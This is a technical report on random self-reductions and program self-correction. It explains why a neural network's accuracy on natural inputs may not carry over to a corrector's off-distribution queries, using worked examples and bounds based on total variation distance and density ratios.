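# Off-distribution queries in random self-reductions of neural networks

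## Random self-reductions and self-correction

A random self-reduction is a rule that recovers the value of a function at one input from its values at several other inputs, which the rule picks at random. It is best known for its use in correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program computes a function correctly on most inputs, but nobody knows which inputs it gets wrong. A self-corrector runs the program on a few random inputs and combines the answers into a value for the input of interest. It repeats this with new random inputs and takes a majority vote of the results. The vote is very likely to be right for every input, including those where the program always fails.

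This procedure doesn't depend on how the program works internally, so the program could be produced by machine learning. In *Program Error Detection/Correction*, a talk to learning theorists, the computer scientist Manuel Blum (1997) proposed combining learning theory with self-correction. Learning theory studies how to build "probably approximately correct" (PAC) programs from examples, and self-correction turns programs that are correct on most instances into programs that are correct on all of them. Blum argued that applying the two in sequence produces "a perfect program from scratch".

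The plan has a gap, because "most instances" can mean different things in the two fields. A PAC learner receives correctly labeled examples from some distribution D and outputs a program. *Unconditional Quantum PAC Learning Advantage in the Large Error Regime* (2026) gives the guarantee in the form that, except with probability δ, the program has error at most ε under D. *Learning MSO-definable hypotheses on string* (2017) states the assumption behind guarantees of this kind, which is that the training examples and the new examples that determine the error come from the same fixed, unknown distribution. A self-corrector needs the program to be right on most of the random inputs that the reduction generates, and the reduction fixes the distribution of those inputs regardless of D. If the two distributions differ, the learner may meet its guarantee and still output a program that the corrector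 cannot use.

### The definition

Erata, Paradise and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Randomized Reductions*, give a convenient modern definition. Let f be a function from a set X of inputs to a set Y of outputs, and let r be a random string. A random self-reduction for f consists of k *query functions* q₁, …, qₖ and one *recovery function* p. Each query function takes x and r and produces a query point uᵢ = qᵢ(x, r), an input at which the reduction needs the value of f. The recovery function takes x, r and the k values, and returns f(x):

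f(x) = p(x, r, f(u₁), …, f(uₖ)).

This equation must hold for every x and every r. The definition also requires that, for any fixed x, the query points u₁ and u₂ are each uniformly distributed over X when r is uniform.

Each query point must be uniformly distributed on its own, but the points within one trial may depend on each other. They usually do, because together they must determine f(x). Erata and colleagues illustrate this with a privacy protocol in which a weak device needs to obtain f(x) while keeping x secret. The device sends two query points to two separate servers that do not communicate. Each server receives a uniformly random input, which carries no information about x. If the servers shared their inputs, they could often work out x immediately.

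Random self-reductions are useful for repairing programs because the probability that a query hits a bad input is the same for every x. A program's *error density* under a distribution is the probability that the program is wrong on an input drawn from that distribution, and the *query distribution* is the distribution of a single query point. The program answers each query wrongly with probability equal to its error density under the query distribution, even if x lies where its errors are most concentrated.

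The queries in a random self-reduction need not be uniformly distributed. In *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets*, Feigenbaum and Fortnow require only that the i-th query have the same distribution for any two inputs of the same length. They also allow recovery to fail for up to a quarter of the random strings, and they consider adaptive reductions, which choose later queries based on earlier answers. Such a reduction still links performance on a single hard input to average performance, but the average is over the distribution that the reduction induces.

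Many functions probably have no random self-reduction. Feigenbaum and Fortnow proved that NP-complete problems, such as deciding whether a logical formula has a satisfying assignment, have no non-adaptive random self-reduction unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its third level. Most theorists believe that this hierarchy of complexity classes is infinite. The functions that do have random self-reductions tend to have algebraic structure. For four decades experts found these reductions by hand, but Erata and colleagues' system, Bitween, now searches for them automatically.

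### Linear functions

The simplest corrector, from Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld (1993), in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*, works for linear functions over a finite group. A finite group here is a finite set with an addition that one can undo, such as the integers modulo 101, where sums wrap round from 100 to 0. A function f is linear if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all x and y. Rearranging gives

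f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r).

This is a random self-reduction with two queries, r and x + r. The corrector picks r uniformly. The point x + r is also uniform, because for any target y, exactly one choice of r, namely r = y − x, makes x + r equal to y, so every y is equally likely (Rubinfeld and Chronis, 2006, *Randomness and Computation, Lecture 2*).

Suppose we want f(5), where f(x) = 7x modulo 101. The corrector draws r = 60 and runs the program on 65 and 60, but never on 5 itself. A correct program returns 51 and 16, and the difference is 35, which is 7 × 5.

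Suppose the program has an error density of 5% under the uniform distribution. A trial can fail only if the program errs on r or on x + r. The *union bound* states that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the trial fails with probability at most 5% + 5% = 10%. The bound applies even though r and x + r are strongly dependent, because it does not require the events to be independent.

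The original 5% error rate is an average over inputs, so the program may be wrong every time on some of them. The 10% rate is higher, but it holds for each input separately and the randomness comes from r, so repetition helps. We can run 15 trials with independent choices of r and take the most common answer. This answer can be wrong only if at least 8 trials fail, which happens about 3 times in 100,000 if each trial fails with probability 10%. The procedure takes 30 runs of the program instead of one.

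In general, the number of trials grows only logarithmically with the desired reliability. *Randomness and Computation, Lecture 12* (Rubinfeld and Rawangwong, 2026) works this out for an error density of at most one eighth, where each trial succeeds with probability at least three quarters. By the Chernoff bound, which limits the probability that a sum of independent random outcomes is far from its expected value, some constant times log(1/β) trials reduce the failure probability to β.

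The argument makes no assumption about where the errors lie. Suppose the program for 7x modulo 101 is wrong only on 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, an error density just under 5%. Run directly on 3, it fails every time. A trial of the corrector for x = 3 can fail only if r or r + 3 falls between 0 and 4, which happens for 8 of the 101 possible values of r. The linear corrector tolerates errors even if an adversary chooses where they lie, as long as they are few under the query distribution. A weaker guarantee would cover only errors scattered at random, as in the noise model of *Recovery Reductions, Conjectures, and Barriers* (2025), where the corrupted inputs are a uniformly random subset. The stronger guarantee is useful for learned programs, whose mistakes are rarely scattered at random.

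Two queries at error density ε give a failure probability of at most 2ε per trial, and the vote needs this to be below one half, so ε must be below one quarter. No corrector can handle an error density of one quarter or more for linear functions in general. For example, a parity function returns the parity of a chosen subset of the bits in a string, and any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all strings. Suppose a program matches the first function on half of the disputed strings, matches the second on the other half, and is right wherever the two agree. Its error density is exactly one quarter with respect to both, so nobody can tell from its outputs which of the two it was meant to compute. Rubinfeld and Rawangwong show that this ambiguity disappears below one quarter, where at most one linear function can be that close to the program.

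### Polynomials

Linear functions are easy to compute anyway. A result for low-degree polynomials, usually credited to the computer scientist Richard Lipton, made self-correction widely applicable. According to Feigenbaum and Fortnow, Beaver and Feigenbaum had already described the construction in terms of arithmetic circuits, and Lipton was the first to state it for polynomials.

Let f be a polynomial of degree d in m variables over a finite field, for instance the integers modulo a prime larger than d + 1. To find f(x), the corrector picks a random vector r with m coordinates and considers the line of points x + tr, where t runs over the field. Along this line, g(t) = f(x + tr) is a polynomial in t of degree at most d, so any d + 1 of its values determine it. The corrector runs the program on the points x + tr for t = 1, 2, …, d + 1, fits a polynomial of degree at most d through the answers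 (interpolation), and evaluates it at t = 0, where the line passes through x.

Every point on the line with t ≠ 0 is uniformly distributed, because multiplying a uniform vector by a nonzero t and adding x only permutes the possible vectors. The corrector does not query the point at t = 0, which is x itself. Sudan, Redlich and Saraf (2007) use the union bound in *Advanced Complexity Theory, Lecture 16* to show that one trial fails with probability at most (d + 1)ε if the program has error density ε under the uniform distribution.

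Multiplication modulo 101 shows the steps. The function f(a, b) = ab has degree 2, so three queries suffice, and interpolation reduces to the formula

f(x) = 3f(x + r) − 3f(x + 2r) + f(x + 3r).

Let x = (3, 4) and let the corrector draw r = (50, 7). The query points are (53, 11), (2, 18) and (52, 25), with products 78, 36 and 88 modulo 101. Then 3 × 78 − 3 × 36 + 88 = 214, which reduces modulo 101 to 12, the product of 3 and 4.

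Lipton's main example was the permanent of a matrix, which is defined like the determinant but without the minus signs. Each way of picking one entry from each row, with no two in the same column, gives a product of the picked entries, and the permanent is the sum of these products. No fast algorithm for it is known, and a fast one would solve a large class of counting problems. The permanent of an n × n matrix is a polynomial of degree n in the entries, so the permanents of n + 1 random matrices are enough to recover the permanent of any given matrix. An algorithm that computed permanents quickly for nearly all matrices over a large enough field would therefore yield one that works for every matrix.

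### How many errors a corrector tolerates

The same reasoning covers any reduction of this form. If it makes k queries and the program has error density ε under the query distribution, one trial fails with probability at most kε. As Trevisan (2004), in *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity*, puts it for uniform queries, the trial succeeds with probability at least 1 − kε. A majority vote then amplifies the success, provided that

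kε < 1/2.

A corrector that makes more queries therefore needs a program with a lower error density. The linear corrector works at any error density below 25%, while the three-query corrector for products needs less than about 17%. For the permanent of a 20 × 20 matrix, which takes 21 queries, the limit is about 2.4%.

A function may have several reductions with different limits. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) describes Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's corrector for multiplication, which splits both factors at random, x = x₁ + x₂ and y = y₁ + y₂, and adds the four products x₁y₁, x₁y₂, x₂y₁ and x₂y₂. It makes one more query than interpolation but works for any modulus, prime or not. According to the guide, the error density must be at most 1/16, so that all four answers are right at least three quarters of the time.

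Working close to the limit is expensive. A standard form of the Chernoff bound shows that ln(1/β) / (2(1/2 − kε)²) trials are enough to push the failure probability below β. For one failure in 100,000, that comes to 36 trials when kε is 0.1 and to about 2,300 when kε is 0.45. (The bound is generous: the exact calculation above needed only about 15 trials to get near that target.)

For polynomials of high degree, the condition can be relaxed by querying many more than d + 1 points on the line and finding the polynomial that passes through most of the answers. This is the decoding problem for Reed–Solomon codes, a family of error-correcting codes. A trial can then succeed despite a few wrong answers, and if the field is much larger than the degree, the corrector tolerates error densities up to nearly one quarter regardless of the degree. This increases the largest ε the corrector can tolerate,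 but ε is still an error density under the query distribution.

### Test accuracy and the query distribution

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numerical parameters. A training algorithm sets them by repeatedly running the network on example inputs with known right answers, measuring how far the outputs are from those answers, and adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The examples come from some source, such as photographs on the web or a hospital's patient records, and the distribution of inputs from that source is called the *training distribution*. Developers usually hold back some of the examples, run the trained network on them, and report the share it gets right, called the *test accuracy*.

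Test accuracy is thus an estimate of error density, and often a good one. A network that errs on 500 of 10,000 held-out images has an error density of 5%, give or take half a percentage point, but this estimate applies only to images from the same source. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a hypothetical tax authority whose fraud detector is 90% accurate, and specifies in a footnote that this means 90% on filings sampled at random from the US population. In this report, *natural inputs* are inputs from the distribution on which a network was trained and tested, and an input is *off-distribution* if it is unlikely or impossible under that distribution. A test set of natural inputs does not measure how the network behaves off-distribution.

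Self-correction can take a program that is right on every natural input and make it wrong on most of them. In the earlier example, f(x) = 7x modulo 101, suppose the natural inputs are the digits 0 to 9, and a learned program gets all ten right but returns 0 on everything else. Its test accuracy is 100%, but under the uniform distribution it is wrong on 91 of 101 inputs, an error density of 90%. When the linear corrector is applied at x = 3, both query points are digits for only 7 of the 101 values of r, and those trials give the right answer, 21. For 89 values the trial gives 0, so the majority vote is almost always 0. The same happens for every digit from 1 to 9.

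The original definition of a self-corrector, as Warmbrand reports it, specifies a distribution and requires a correct result only if the program's error under that distribution is small, so no theorem has failed here. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026), which uses self-correctors to evaluate learned models, still defines them for a class of functions together with a distribution, and notes that they typically need assumptions about the distribution.

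Blum's plan does work when the learner trains on the query distribution. General PAC learning must succeed under any distribution, so we can choose the uniform one, as much of learning theory does. *Unconditional Quantum PAC Learning Advantage in the Large Error Regime*, for example, considers only the uniform distribution. The linear and polynomial correctors require a program with a small enough error on uniformly random inputs. But training such a program requires right answers for those inputs. They are easy to compute for 7x modulo 101, but for a network trained on photographs, a uniformly random input is an array of random pixel values, which may have no right answer.

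## What the query points look like and whether they have a right answer

To correct a network on an input x, the linear corrector runs the network on x + r and on r, where r is random. We can shift any input made of numbers this way, so we can work out exactly what a network would receive if x were an image or a matrix. But whether the answers at those points determine f(x) depends on f.

### The query distribution in three cases

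An 8-bit grayscale image is a list of pixel values, each a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The corrector draws a random shift from 0 to 255 for each pixel and adds it modulo 256, so a pixel of 200 with a shift of 100 becomes 44. Whatever its starting value, the shifted pixel is uniformly distributed, just as x + r was modulo 101. Because the shifts are independent across pixels, the whole query is uniform noise. A photograph of a cat, a scanned digit and a black square all produce queries with the same distribution.

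Uniform noise lacks the regularities of natural images. Neighboring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, but in uniform noise they differ by 85 gray levels on average. Suppose the natural inputs are 28-by-28-pixel scans of handwritten digits, and at least half of the 784 pixels in every scan are completely black. A uniformly random image contains about three black pixels on average. The probability that at least half of its pixels are black is below 1 in 10⁷⁰⁰, so in practice no query will look like a scan.

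Brightness does not really wrap round from white to black, and it may seem more natural to treat the pixels as real numbers and add Gaussian noise. But no distribution is uniform over all real numbers, so x + r can no longer have exactly the same distribution as r. It can only come close. The usual measure of closeness is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. For two Gaussians that differ only in their means, Devroye, Mehrabian and Reddad (2018), in *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians*, give an exact formula. If the noise has standard deviation σ in every pixel, the distance between x + r and r is

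2Φ(‖x‖ / 2σ) − 1.

Here ‖x‖ is the norm of the image (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values), and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z.

A 28 by 28 image x with 100 white pixels of value 1 on a black background of value 0 has a norm of 10. The distance between the distributions of the noise r and the query x + r limits how many errors the corrector can tolerate. If the network errs on r with probability ε, it errs on x + r with probability at most ε plus this distance. These two probabilities must add up to less than one half for the majority vote to work.

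| Noise per pixel (σ) | Distance between x + r and r | Chance that a black pixel lands between 0 and 1 | Error density on noise must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9999% | 34% | no guarantee |
| 10 | 38% | 4% | 5.9% |
| 40 | 10% | 1% | 20% |
| 400 | 1% | 0.1% | 24.5% |

A distance of 1% thus requires a standard deviation near 400, which is 400 times the range from black to white. The noise has a norm of about 11,000, compared with 10 for the image. With very mild noise, the picture stays recognizable and a network may well classify it correctly. But every query then lies close to x, so if the network's errors cluster around x, it can get all the queries wrong.

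*Low Degree Testing over the Reals* (2022), a paper on checking and correcting functions of real numbers, shrinks the input instead of enlarging the noise. For linear functions, it scales a distant input p down into a ball around zero and takes the median of f(p − r) + f(r) over Gaussian r with standard deviation 1. Our image would have to shrink 400-fold to bring the distance down to 1%. The corrector would then multiply the answer, including any error, by 400. The network would still receive noise, and all 784 pixels would fall between 0 and 1 about once in 10³⁶⁶ queries.

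The permanent also has a natural class of inputs, which is the matrices of zeros and ones. Such a matrix can record which of ten workers can do which of ten jobs, and its permanent is the number of ways to give every worker a different job they can do.

Even with this restriction, exact computation is #P-hard (#P is the class of counting problems mentioned earlier). *Approximating Permanent of Random Matrices with Vanishing Mean* (2019) gives this hardness as the reason recent research concentrates on approximate answers and random matrices.

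The corrector finds the permanent of a 10 by 10 matrix x modulo 101 by querying 11 matrices of the form x + tr. If r has the entry 37 in some position, then at t = 3 a 0 in that position of x becomes 10 and a 1 becomes 11. Each entry of a query is equally likely to take any of 101 values, so the probability that all 100 entries are zeros and ones is (2/101)¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁷⁰. A matrix with an entry of 57 doesn't describe workers and jobs, but its permanent modulo 101 is still well defined because the sum of products can be calculated for any entries. A computer can do this in a fraction of a second at this size, so we could label as many random matrices as we want and train on them.

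For large matrices this stops being practical. *The Computational Complexity of Linear Optics* (2010) says that Lipton's interpolation tolerates errors on a 1/(3n) fraction of n by n matrices. It also states a much stronger theorem, that over a large enough prime field, computing the permanent correctly on even a 1/poly(n) fraction of uniformly random matrices is #P-hard. A network that met the corrector's requirement for large n would therefore be a breakthrough in itself. *Sampling and the complexity of nature* (2020) describes the reduction for the permanent as the original proof that #P problems are hard on average.

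Cryptographers value these reductions for the same reason. *The Average-Case Complexity of Counting Cliques in Erdos-Renyi Hypergraphs* (2019) explains that anyone who needs a hard instance of a random self-reducible problem can generate a random one. The instances people use are then random, so there is no mismatch.

### Queries that look random but depend on x

A query can contain plenty of randomness and still have a distribution that changes with x. Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate self-correction with a program P for addition and subtraction modulo n, which they correct with the rule

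C(x, +, y) = P(P(x, +, u), +, P(y, −, u)),

where u is random. The inner calls compute x + u and y − u, and the outer call adds the results, so u cancels. Suppose P is wrong on 15% of its inputs, scattered independently at random, and n is large. Each call then fails about 15% of the time, so all three succeed at least 55% of the time, and a majority vote gives the right answer.

However, the first call always has x as its first argument. In an addition table with one row for each first argument, this call is always a random entry in row x. Let n = 100, and suppose P's only mistake is to add an extra 1 whenever the first argument is 7. Only 1% of the table is wrong, but C never computes 7 + y correctly, no matter how many votes it takes, because its first call is wrong for every u. The outer call has a similar weakness, since its arguments always add up to x + y when the inner calls are right.

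Goldwasser and colleagues assume scattered errors, so their example is correct. The linear corrector would also handle the faulty row by shifting both arguments, computing P(x + u, +, y + v), and subtracting P(u, +, v). Each query is a uniformly random pair that hits row 7 with probability 1%, so a trial fails at most 2% of the time. But the corrector must then compute x + u and y + v without P, and these are the kind of additions P was supposed to perform.

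### The sigmoid and other functions of real numbers

Erata and colleagues' search system, Bitween, found a reduction for the sigmoid function s(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which squeezes any real number into the range between 0 and 1 and is common in neural networks. Erata and colleagues believe it is the first known for this function:

s(x) = s(x + r)(s(r) − 1) / (2s(x + r)s(r) − s(x + r) − s(r)).

The formula works because s/(1 − s), the odds for a probability s, equals eˣ. Dividing the odds at x + r by the odds at r therefore gives the odds at x, which the formula converts back into the value of s at x.

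The identity is exact, but it needs very precise values of s when r is large. At x = 0 and r = 10, both s(x + r) and s(r) are about 0.999955, and the formula returns the correct 0.5. If a network rounds the first value up to 1 and gets the second right, the formula returns 1. If it rounds only the second, the formula returns 0, and if it rounds both, the formula divides zero by zero. Even an error of 0.00001 in the first value can move the result as low as 0.45 or as high as 0.56.

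At x = 0, the formula multiplies a small error in one answer by 1/(4s(r)(1 − s(r))), which is 1 at r = 0, about 38 at r = 5 and about 5,500 at r = 10. Erata and colleagues drew their samples from the interval between −10 and 10 and used an error bound of 0.001. On 31% of that interval, s(r) is within 0.001 of 0 or 1, so a network accurate to 0.001 everywhere could lose all the information the formula needs there.

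Restricting r to small values would reduce the amplification but also keep the queries close to x. The interval also does not provide the uniform query distribution that the formal definition requires. For example, if x = 5 and r is between −10 and 10, the query x + r ranges from −5 to 15, and a quarter of the draws fall outside the interval.

Bitween's benchmark contains 80 mathematical functions, including powers, logarithms and neural network activation functions. Linear regression with a fixed set of queries (x + r, x − r, x·r, x and r) found reductions for 43 of them. When the language model Claude Opus 4.1 proposed other query functions, Bitween found reductions for 64. The same model without Bitween's regression and verification tools found reductions for 51. The fixed set produced none for the widely used activation functions ReLU, GELU and swish, although Erata and colleagues point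 out that a failed search does not prove that no reduction exists.

Some of the identities in these totals randomize less than the definition requires. For a two-input softmax, which turns two scores into probabilities, regression produced the identity f(x + r, y + r) = f(x, y). Every query has the same difference between its arguments as the original input, so a network that errs whenever this difference is 3 will err on every query for such an input, just as P failed on its whole row. Further tests on functions of two vectors, such as the squared length of a cross product, produced reductions that randomize one vector at a time and leave the other unchanged. These identities are true, but they do not protect against errors concentrated at particular values of the unchanged part.

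### Whether a query has a right answer

An off-distribution query may lie outside the function's domain. No angle has a sine of 1.3, so a corrector for the inverse sine cannot use x + r when x = 0.8 and r = 0.5. Likewise, a pixel value of 400 is impossible in an image whose values run from 0 to 1. x + r can fall outside even a convex domain, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. The network computes an output for any list of numbers of the right length, so an invalid query produces no error message. Avoiding this problem requires a reduction whose queries stay in the domain.

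A query can also be a valid input with no right answer. Uniform noise modulo 256 is a valid 8-bit image, but if the task is to identify handwritten digits, 4 is no more correct than 9 as its label. More training data cannot help, because nobody can supply correct labels for such images.

The random matrices for the permanent have right answers, but a network trained on matrices of zeros and ones has never received anything like them. The same is true of products in a finite group. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026), which studies when transformers can solve problems without writing out intermediate steps, uses a reduction for the product g₁g₂…gₙ. It draws random group elements h₀, …, hₙ and replaces each gᵢ with hᵢ₋₁⁻¹gᵢhᵢ. The new sequence is uniformly random, and neighboring h's cancel in its product, so one query is enough to recover the original product.

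Under addition modulo 10, the random elements 7, 2, 9 and 4 turn the problem 3 + 4 + 5 into the query 8 + 1 + 0. The answer to the query is 9. Adding 7 and subtracting 4 gives 12, which is 2 modulo 10, the correct answer to the original problem. If a network fails on such queries, its developers can generate more of them, compute the answers and train the network on both.

### Why missing answers defeat the reduction

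The recovery equation of a random self-reduction must hold for every x and every r. The query points range over the whole domain, so f must be defined everywhere, and its values at noise images must help determine its value at x.

Suppose we give noise images the sensible label "no digit". A perfect network then returns this label for practically every query, whether x shows a 3 or an 8, so the recovery function receives the same answers in both cases. It also receives x, but if it could identify the digit from x alone, the network would be unnecessary. The recovery function therefore cannot tell the digits apart, and the corrector fails even though the network has made no errors.

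No choice of labels for the noise images can make the linear corrector's equation, f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) modulo 10, hold for all images x and r. Setting r = x gives f(2x) = 2f(x), where 2x is the image with every pixel value doubled. If x is a dim scan of a 3 with all pixel values below 128, then 2x is a brighter picture of the same 3, but the equation requires its label to be 6. The same contradiction arises for every digit except 0, and it involves only natural images, so it doesn't depend on how the noise is labeled.

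### People as a source of labels

Researchers encountered the problem of meaningless queries decades ago in *query learning*, where a learning algorithm can make a *membership query*, a request for the label of any input it constructs. Baum and Lang first used small neural networks with random weights as targets, so every query had a right answer. Ordinary training without queries reached 97% accuracy on a target with 20 inputs and 20 hidden units. On two larger targets, it fit only 90% of the training data after 150 hours of computation.

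In 1992 the same two researchers tried query learning on handwritten digits, with people supplying the labels. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) reports that the attempt failed because people's answers were very inconsistent. A typical query was a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) describes many of the images as artificial hybrid characters with no natural meaning. These hybrids still contain traces of real digits, but the uniform noise from a self-corrector contains none.

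Angluin and colleagues proposed letting the labeler answer "I don't know". Their learner may then classify those inputs in any way, since the classification of an image that people cannot identify hardly matters. The learner's running time is allowed to grow with the total size of the set of inputs that receive this answer. That is reasonable if few queries are meaningless, but nearly all of a self-corrector's queries on images would be meaningless.

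The difficulty disappears when an experiment can supply the answer. Settles describes a "robot scientist" that studied yeast metabolism. Each query was a yeast mutant and a mixture of chemicals to grow it in, and the label was whether the mutant thrived. The robot could carry out any such experiment, however odd the mixture. Its method of choosing experiments cut the cost of materials threefold compared with always running the cheapest experiment, and a hundredfold compared with choosing at random.

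### Local membership queries

Another response is to keep the queries close to real data. Awasthi, Feldman and Kanade (2012), in *Learning using Local Membership Queries*, consider n-bit inputs and call a query q-local if it differs from some training example in at most q bits. Their example is a program that learns to predict a diagnosis from patient records. An unrestricted algorithm might construct a record that looks like gibberish to any doctor, but a real record with a few changed entries will probably still make sense.

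Changing a single bit can be very informative. If the unknown function is the parity of a hidden subset of the bits, flipping one bit of a training example changes the label exactly when that bit belongs to the subset, so n queries, one for each bit, reveal the subset. This still works if some of the labels are randomly wrong, whereas learning parities from noisy random examples alone is notoriously difficult.

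The main results of Awasthi and colleagues allow a query to differ from a real example in a number of bits that grows with log n. For example, they show how to learn polynomials with few terms, provided that the data distribution is *locally smooth*, meaning that flipping one bit changes the probability of an input by at most a constant factor. If that factor is 2 and the inputs have 1,000 bits, a query made by flipping 10 bits of a real example is at most 1,024 times less likely than that example. A uniformly random query differs from any given real example in 500 bits on average, and the probability that it differs in 10 or fewer is less than 1 in 10²⁷⁷.

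Many query-learning algorithms rely on distant queries, so allowing only local ones can limit what a learner can do. *Distribution Free Learning with Local Queries* (2016) drops the smoothness assumption and finds that queries that change one bit still help with certain logical formulas. But for finite automata and several other classes, even queries that change up to n^0.99 bits do not help. Any efficient algorithm that used them would yield an efficient algorithm that learns from random examples alone, which is probably impossible for automata.

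A self-corrector cannot restrict its queries to the neighborhood of x, because the query distribution would then depend on x. If every query differed from x in at most q bits, two inputs that differ in more than 2q bits would have no possible query in common. Awasthi and colleagues instead measure distance from the training examples, and this objection does not apply to queries near examples unrelated to x.

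## What accuracy on natural inputs implies at the query points

Even when the queries have right answers, as they do for the permanent, a network's error density on natural inputs implies nothing about its error density at the query points without some further assumption.

### The argument

If a network errs on natural inputs with probability ε, and the reduction draws its queries from a different distribution, these two facts alone put no limit on the network's error rate on the queries, even if ε is zero.

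Perfect accuracy on natural inputs does not limit a network's error on queries that never occur naturally. Suppose a network computes f perfectly, and let S be the set of inputs that never occur naturally. We can change the network's answers anywhere in S, and no test set of natural inputs will reveal the change. If every query falls in S, changing none of the answers leaves the query error at 0%, changing all of them raises it to 100%, and changing some of them can produce any value in between, to within the probability of a single query point. If only some share of the queries falls in S, the query error can lie anywhere from 0 to that share.

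For example, suppose a network correctly computes the permanent of any 10 by 10 matrix modulo 101, and we add a few units that increase the answer by 1 whenever some entry is greater than 1. The new network is still right on every matrix of zeros and ones, but it is right on only about 1 in 10¹⁷⁰ of the corrector's queries. Since all 11 answers in a trial are too large by 1, the interpolated value is too, and the corrector gives a wrong answer for a matrix that the network itself gets right.

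Claiming a low query error requires a third premise, either about how the two distributions overlap or about what function the network has learned. This doesn't show that trained networks do badly on queries, since the original, perfect network also satisfies the first two premises.

### Three bounds from overlapping distributions

Let P be the distribution of natural inputs, Q the query distribution, and B the set of inputs on which the network errs. Then the network's error rate is ε = P(B) on natural inputs and Q(B) on queries.

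The simplest bound uses the total variation distance. B is an event, so its probabilities under P and Q differ by at most that distance:

Q(B) ≤ ε + TV(P, Q).

We used this step for Gaussian noise. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives a version with twice the distance and an extra term for cases where the right answers differ between the two settings. That term is zero here because f is the same in both. The proof in Tian (2024), *Lecture 2*, removes the factor of two.

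A second bound uses the density ratio w(x) = Q(x)/P(x). Domination means that this ratio never exceeds some constant C, so no input is more than C times as likely among the queries as in nature. Adding up Q(x) ≤ C·P(x) over the inputs in B gives

Q(B) ≤ Cε.

Suppose we train and test a network on a mixture in which 10% of the inputs come from the query distribution. The mixture gives every input at least a tenth of its query probability, so C, the largest ratio of query probability to mixture probability, is at most 10. If the network is wrong on 1% of the mixture, it is therefore wrong on at most 10% of the queries. Kalavasis, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024) give the same inequality for squared error in *Transfer Learning Beyond Bounded Density Ratios*, and point out that C can be enormous or infinite even for simple distribution shifts.

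The third bound allows a few inputs to have very large ratios, provided that they are rare. Let M be the second moment of the density ratio, which is the average of w(x)² over natural inputs. It equals the sum of Q(x)²/P(x) over all x. The query error is the sum of w(x)P(x) over B, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

Q(B)² ≤ (sum of w(x)²P(x) over B) × (sum of P(x) over B) ≤ Mε.

Hence Q(B) ≤ √(Mε).

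*Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where domination fails but this bound works. The natural inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the target inputs have density −ln x. The density ratio grows without limit near zero, but its second moment is 2. An error density of 1% on the natural inputs therefore guarantees an error density of at most √0.02, or about 14%, on the target inputs.

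The domination and second-moment bounds belong to one family. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence*, prove a bound for every order α above 1, with ε raised to the power (α − 1)/α. Setting α = 2 gives the square root of ε. As α grows, the power approaches 1 and the bound approaches Cε.

The upper bound on query error can be improved only slightly if all we know about the distributions is the moment M. For a given network, an adversary can choose a query distribution that multiplies the probability of every input the network gets wrong by the same factor and reduces the rest to compensate. The query error is then √((M − 1)ε), and the moment does not exceed M. For M = 59 and ε = 0.0001, this error is 7.6%, and the upper bound is 7.7%.

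### An example with biased bits

Suppose the natural inputs are strings of n independent bits, each equal to 1 with probability 0.4. The reduction's queries are uniformly random, so each bit equals 1 with probability 0.5. Every string can occur under both distributions, and it is hard to tell from a single bit which distribution a string came from.

The density ratio is 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 for a bit that equals 1 and 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83 for a bit that equals 0. The ratio for a whole string is the product of the ratios of its bits, so it is largest for the string of all ones, where it equals 1.25ⁿ. With 100 bits this is about 5 billion, so the domination bound is useless unless ε is extremely small.

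The second moment also multiplies across bits. Each bit contributes a factor of 0.25/0.4 + 0.25/0.6 = 25/24, so M = (25/24)ⁿ, which is only about 59 for 100 bits. The all-ones string has a huge ratio, but it almost never occurs, even among the queries.

The table compares the bounds for n = 100. The last column gives the exact worst case, which occurs when the network's errors fall on the strings with the most ones.

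| Error on natural inputs | Total variation bound | Domination bound | Second-moment bound | Largest possible query error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 69% | no guarantee | 7.7% | 4.5% |
| 0.1% | 69% | no guarantee | 24% | 14% |
| 1% | 70% | no guarantee | 77% | 38% |

If the error on natural inputs is at most 0.1%, the second-moment bound keeps the error at the query points below 25%, the linear corrector's limit. With an error of 0.01% on natural inputs, the guarantee would also cover a corrector that makes six queries.

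An error density of 1% on natural inputs is not low enough for the corrector, though many developers would accept it. A network that errs on every string with at least 52 ones is wrong on 1% of natural inputs and 38% of queries. The query error rate is above the corrector's limit, so tightening the bound would not make 1% low enough.

For n = 784, the number of pixels in a small digit scan, the second moment is about 8 × 10¹³. To guarantee a query error below 25%, the error on natural inputs would have to be below 1 in 10¹⁵, and no test set is large enough to establish that. A natural string has about 314 ones on average and a query has 392, both with a standard deviation of about 14. The shift in each bit is the same as before, but with this many bits the two distributions hardly overlap. A network that errs on every string with at least 353 ones is therefore right on 99.8% of natural inputs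 and wrong on 99.8% of queries.

The mostly black digit scans described earlier are much further from uniform noise, and nearly all queries have probability zero under the natural distribution. The density ratio is infinite at those queries and the total variation distance is almost 1, so none of the three bounds gives a guarantee.

### Domination in average-case complexity

Complexity theorists use domination to decide when a reduction preserves average performance. The idea comes from Leonid Levin's 1986 theory of average-case complexity, which pairs each computational problem with a distribution over its inputs. In *Average-Case Complexity*, Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008) define a reduction from one such pair to another as an efficiently computable map g that meets two conditions. The first is that g(x) has the same answer as x. The second, domination, is that when x is drawn from the first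 distribution D, the probability that g(x) equals any particular y is at most p(n) times the probability of y under the second distribution D′, where p is a polynomial and n is the input length.

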